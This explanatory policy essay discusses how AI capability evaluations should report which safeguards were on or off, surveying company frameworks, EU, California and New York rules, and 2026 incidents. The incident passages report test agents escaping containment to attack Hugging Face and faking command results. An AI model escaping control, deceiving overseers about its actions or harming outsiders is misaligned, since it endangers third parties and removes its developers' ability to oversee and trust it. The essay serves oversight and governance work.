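The researchers tried this on four models of the time. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated ability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that the released models almost never refused. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70 to 75 percent correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 55 percent, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 45 percent. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a classifier rated unsafe. GPT-4o complied with about half of these, and the other three models complied with 10 to 15 percent.

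Both measures were needed to distinguish o1 from the other models, because its ability scores were similar to GPT-4o's and its compliance rates were similar to Claude's and Gemini's. The sample was so small that the difference between 10 and 15 percent is only two questions, but the gap in compliance between GPT-4o and the rest is unlikely to be due to chance.

Few companies published enough for this kind of comparison. OpenAI did best in the researchers' survey, with detailed results for both versions of o1. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude without stating how often it refused, and had published no results with the safeguards on. Google had published results for Gemini 1.5 only with the safeguards on. Meta reported in one sentence that Llama 3.1 gave attackers no meaningful help, without stating which version it had tested. A restatement published four months later,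 *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), found only basic refusal tests from Alibaba for Qwen 2.5 and no safety tests from DeepSeek for R1.

### Objections to paired reporting

One objection is that a developer needs to show only that the model can't do the harmful task or that the product reliably refuses it, because either is enough for safety. Bowen and colleagues reply that the other result is still useful for planning. Their reply is strongest for a capable model that refuses, because a new jailbreak or theft of the model could suddenly remove the refusals. For a weak model, the refusal test is mainly practice for testing its successor.

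Cost is another objection to testing in two configurations, though the paper doesn't discuss it. Running every test in both could nearly double the bill, and tests that need human experts are expensive, so a developer can run only a sample of the tasks in the second configuration. A hundred runs give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is easily small enough to reveal a gap like the one between Astra's exploit-writing scores for ordinary and vetted users.

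The results might also help attackers by showing which models are worth stealing or jailbreaking. Bowen and colleagues would let developers publish only whether a model crossed a threshold and share the details confidentially with a government institute, which would write a public summary. The score seems less sensitive than a list of routes on which a safeguard doesn't run. A developer that finds such a route can close it before publishing, as Anthropic did with its contractor platforms.

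Finally, a developer may have to create a helpful-only version of a model just for the report, and that version is a security risk. The researchers answer that strict access controls can manage this risk. They were thinking mainly of people gaining access to the model, but the incidents of 2026 showed that a model under test can do the damage itself. Any rule that requires more tests with reduced safeguards must therefore also require developers to contain those tests.

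### What the 2026 releases disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic now publish results both with and without some of their safeguards. These examples come from four of their releases:

| Model and test | Layers stated or shown to be off | Layers stated or shown to be on |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, jailbreaks by AISI (June) | None | All the final safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra, jailbreaks (September) | Production safeguards | Safety training |
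| GPT-6 Astra, exploit requests (September) | Some blocks, for vetted users only | The ordinary product's layers, for everyone else |
| Mythos 5.1, cyberattacks (September) | Described once as all safeguards, once as only some | Safety training, judging by its refusals |
| Opus 5.5, malicious use of agents (September) | Extra production safeguards | Safety training |
| Opus 5.5, influence campaigns (September) | Refusal training | Not relevant to the ability measured |

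This is much better than the "low-refusal" label of 2024. But comparing two results shows the effect of the layers only if the tasks stay the same while the layers change. Astra's exploit requests meet this condition, so the difference between 2.4 and 92 percent can be attributed to the access program. The two Opus 5.5 tests don't meet it, so the difference between their results doesn't measure the effect of the layers.

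Dividing results into "before" and "after" is also too coarse for these products. Astra has an ordinary version and a version for vetted defenders, and neither is helpful-only. A developer that published results only for the helpful-only model and the ordinary version would leave out the version for vetted defenders, which gives real users the most dangerous help.

### How company frameworks use the two kinds of evidence

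OpenAI uses a model's capabilities to decide which safeguards it needs, then assesses whether those safeguards are good enough. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys a model at the High threshold. A model at the Critical threshold also needs them during development. In September 2026, OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, making it the first model at that level.

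OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" risk. A critical post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the standard "super vague" because sufficiently minimizing the risk would be enough at any level of danger. The criticism is fair for the general standard, which describes the outcome OpenAI wants without specifying a test result that would count as falling short.

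OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, treats a one-time capability test as a lower bound. The company then judges the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. If it accepts that risk, it records its reasons and foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold. This is useful because changing a layer of defense is one such condition.

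The document's procedures apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and to internal deployments only "in some cases", for risks from circumventing oversight. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that ran most of the attack on Hugging Face, so the procedures may not have applied to it.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, most of the existing document dated to 2023. As part of this change, OpenAI already requires its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Before the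 incident, it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its largest training runs.

So OpenAI's scores from before and after August may come from different configurations, even on the same benchmark. Readers need to know whether the monitor ended any runs.

The full revision has taken longer. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and adds that a framework to codify this is still in progress. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* organized the safeguards by stage:

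- sandboxes during research
- alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use
- protection against misuse and misalignment at scale after release

Since Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, the policy has relied on regular Risk Reports, which combine a model's abilities, the ways someone could misuse them and the safeguards in place into one judgment of risk. In principle, this is the right way to use both kinds of evidence. But the first report left out the contractor platforms, so it combined the models' abilities with safeguards that one group of users didn't have.

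The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels for the company's models. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before releasing the model. For some abilities related to AI research, it also reviews one before large internal deployments. The capability test triggers the review, but the safety case then has to depend mostly on evidence about the safeguards.

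### What the EU asks for

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, as *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* summarizes. They must also document their evaluation methods and results for regulators, but they don't have to make this documentation public.

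The duties began in August 2025. According to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*, the European Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until a year later. It can now also demand to test a model itself. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying access to models would become mandatory "where necessary".

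The Code of Practice gives developers a way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. The safety chapter of the final July 2025 text comes close to what Bowen and colleagues wanted on access. Under the chapter, developers' evaluation teams should be able to use the model version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model, if one exists. After release, independent outside evaluators should generally get free access to that version too. Testers should also put in at least as much elicitation effort as a realistic attacker would.

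Developers send the resulting model report to the Commission's AI Office. They publish at most a summary, and only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office can therefore know a test's conditions even when everyone else sees only the score.

### What California and New York ask for

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has required large developers to publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement. They must regularly send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. A developer could meet these requirements without stating whether its classifiers were on during a particular test.

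New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, follows a similar approach and is due to take effect in January 2027. The rules differ more on how quickly developers must report incidents:

| Rule | Time to report |
|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from learning that the model was involved |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
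| New York | 72 hours |

These deadlines apply only to events that count as incidents. In California, loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in that exposes passwords doesn't qualify on that ground. A model deceiving its developer can also count if the deception undermines the developer's controls or monitoring and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

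This exclusion is sensible, because otherwise a successful deception test would be reportable. But it is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack was reportable, since agents there faked the results of some commands in a test designed to measure hacking rather than deception. OpenAI could argue that the fakes did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the state could argue that the rule is meant to cover a model doing this unprompted.

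### Does the research exemption cover a test that harms outsiders?

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a developer places a model on the market or puts it into service. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* notes that other EU law still applies to such work and that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions.

In October 2026, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays the legal dispute from that report. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, considers it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape from a test as putting it into service. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the AI Office won't enforce the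 Act during testing, but argued that it can once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such a model to a virus that escapes from a laboratory.

The Act may treat the two models in the Hugging Face attack differently. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public, so if it was on the EU market, OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that it was testing Sol before release. The Commission would find it harder to apply the Act to the research model, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Springlex's *Preamble Recitals* reproduces, excludes models used for research before they reach the market. The Act might then clearly apply only to Sol, which ran about 5 percent of the agents.

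The exception for real-world testing also leaves the question open. The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. An agent that attacks a real company is operating in real-world conditions, but OpenAI intended its agents to stay inside the laboratory.

The Commission's position makes sense as policy, since a broad exemption would give the lightest regulation to configurations with the fewest layers of defense. The position's legal basis is weaker, because the exemption depends on when an activity takes place and not on who gets hurt.

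The incidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The question would then be whether the company had properly assessed the danger of its own tests, rather than whether the escaped agent was a product.

### The Commission's inquiries so far

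Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the Commission's first requests to leading developers cover security, external evaluation and monitoring of model use. The security questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of. These are largely about how a test is configured.

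On October 9, the European Commission held a special meeting of its scientific advisers to discuss incidents of lost control, according to its *AI Scientific Panel*. The panel's members include Hjalmar Wijk, who took part in the outside investigation at OpenAI, and Adam Gleave, who co-wrote the FAR.AI proposal.

As of December 6, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Stanciuc relays a Bloomberg report that it could open them in December or January, and a spokesperson's statement that it was still assessing the companies' replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organizations based in the EU. If it finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3 percent of yearly sales.

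The exemption would not protect the companies from other laws. Bot Mutiny also reports that a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. The US Federal Trade Commission has demanded documents from both companies on safety incidents.

### Seven things a reader needs to know about a score

In a policy paper, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company describes its July tests as running "with reduced safeguards". That warns readers not to treat the results as results for the product, but it doesn't tell them which layers were missing. These seven items would:

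| Item | What to state | Possible mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact snapshot, and whether it is released, partly trained or helpful-only | Applying an early snapshot's score to the final model |
| Layers | Whether each one was on, off or relaxed | Reading "no classifiers" as "no refusals" |
| Harness | The system prompt, memory and surrounding software | Taking behavior under a bare research prompt for behavior in the product |
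| Tools | What the model could use, and with which permissions | Taking a missing tool for a missing ability |
| Network access | Offline, limited or open, and how the tester checked | Crediting a model with answers it looked up |
| Effort | Attempts, time and computing budget, and the testers' skill | Comparing one attempt with the best of 20 |
| Refusals | How many there were, and how the tester scored them | Taking unwillingness for inability |

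Readers need the first two items together. OpenAI points out that models in its research environments may not have finished their safety and alignment training. Switching off the classifiers around such a model leaves less protection than switching them off around a released one.

Testers should also record how they checked each condition. Before the incidents at Irregular, Anthropic mistakenly believed that its models had no internet access, and could have reported this in good faith. It could have made the same mistake about the classifiers on its contractor platforms. "We blocked all outside connections and tested this before each run" is much stronger evidence than "offline".

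In the invented test of a three-machine network, the safety-trained model captured 31 flags in 100 runs. Suppose the tester publishes the score with this note:

> We tested the final release version with its safety training in place and its classifiers turned off. The model ran in a research harness without scope limits and had command line and network tools. The network was sealed, and we checked the seal before each run. Each run allowed one attempt and had a two-hour limit. The model refused in 50 runs, which we counted as failures.

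The reader now knows that the model tried 50 times and succeeded 31 times. If it had never refused, it could probably have captured between 31 and 81 flags with the same effort, a range that includes the helpful-only model's 78. The reader also knows that the classifiers were off, so the 31 successes don't estimate what the public could get from the product. The note is only a few lines long and contains nothing that would help someone attack the system.
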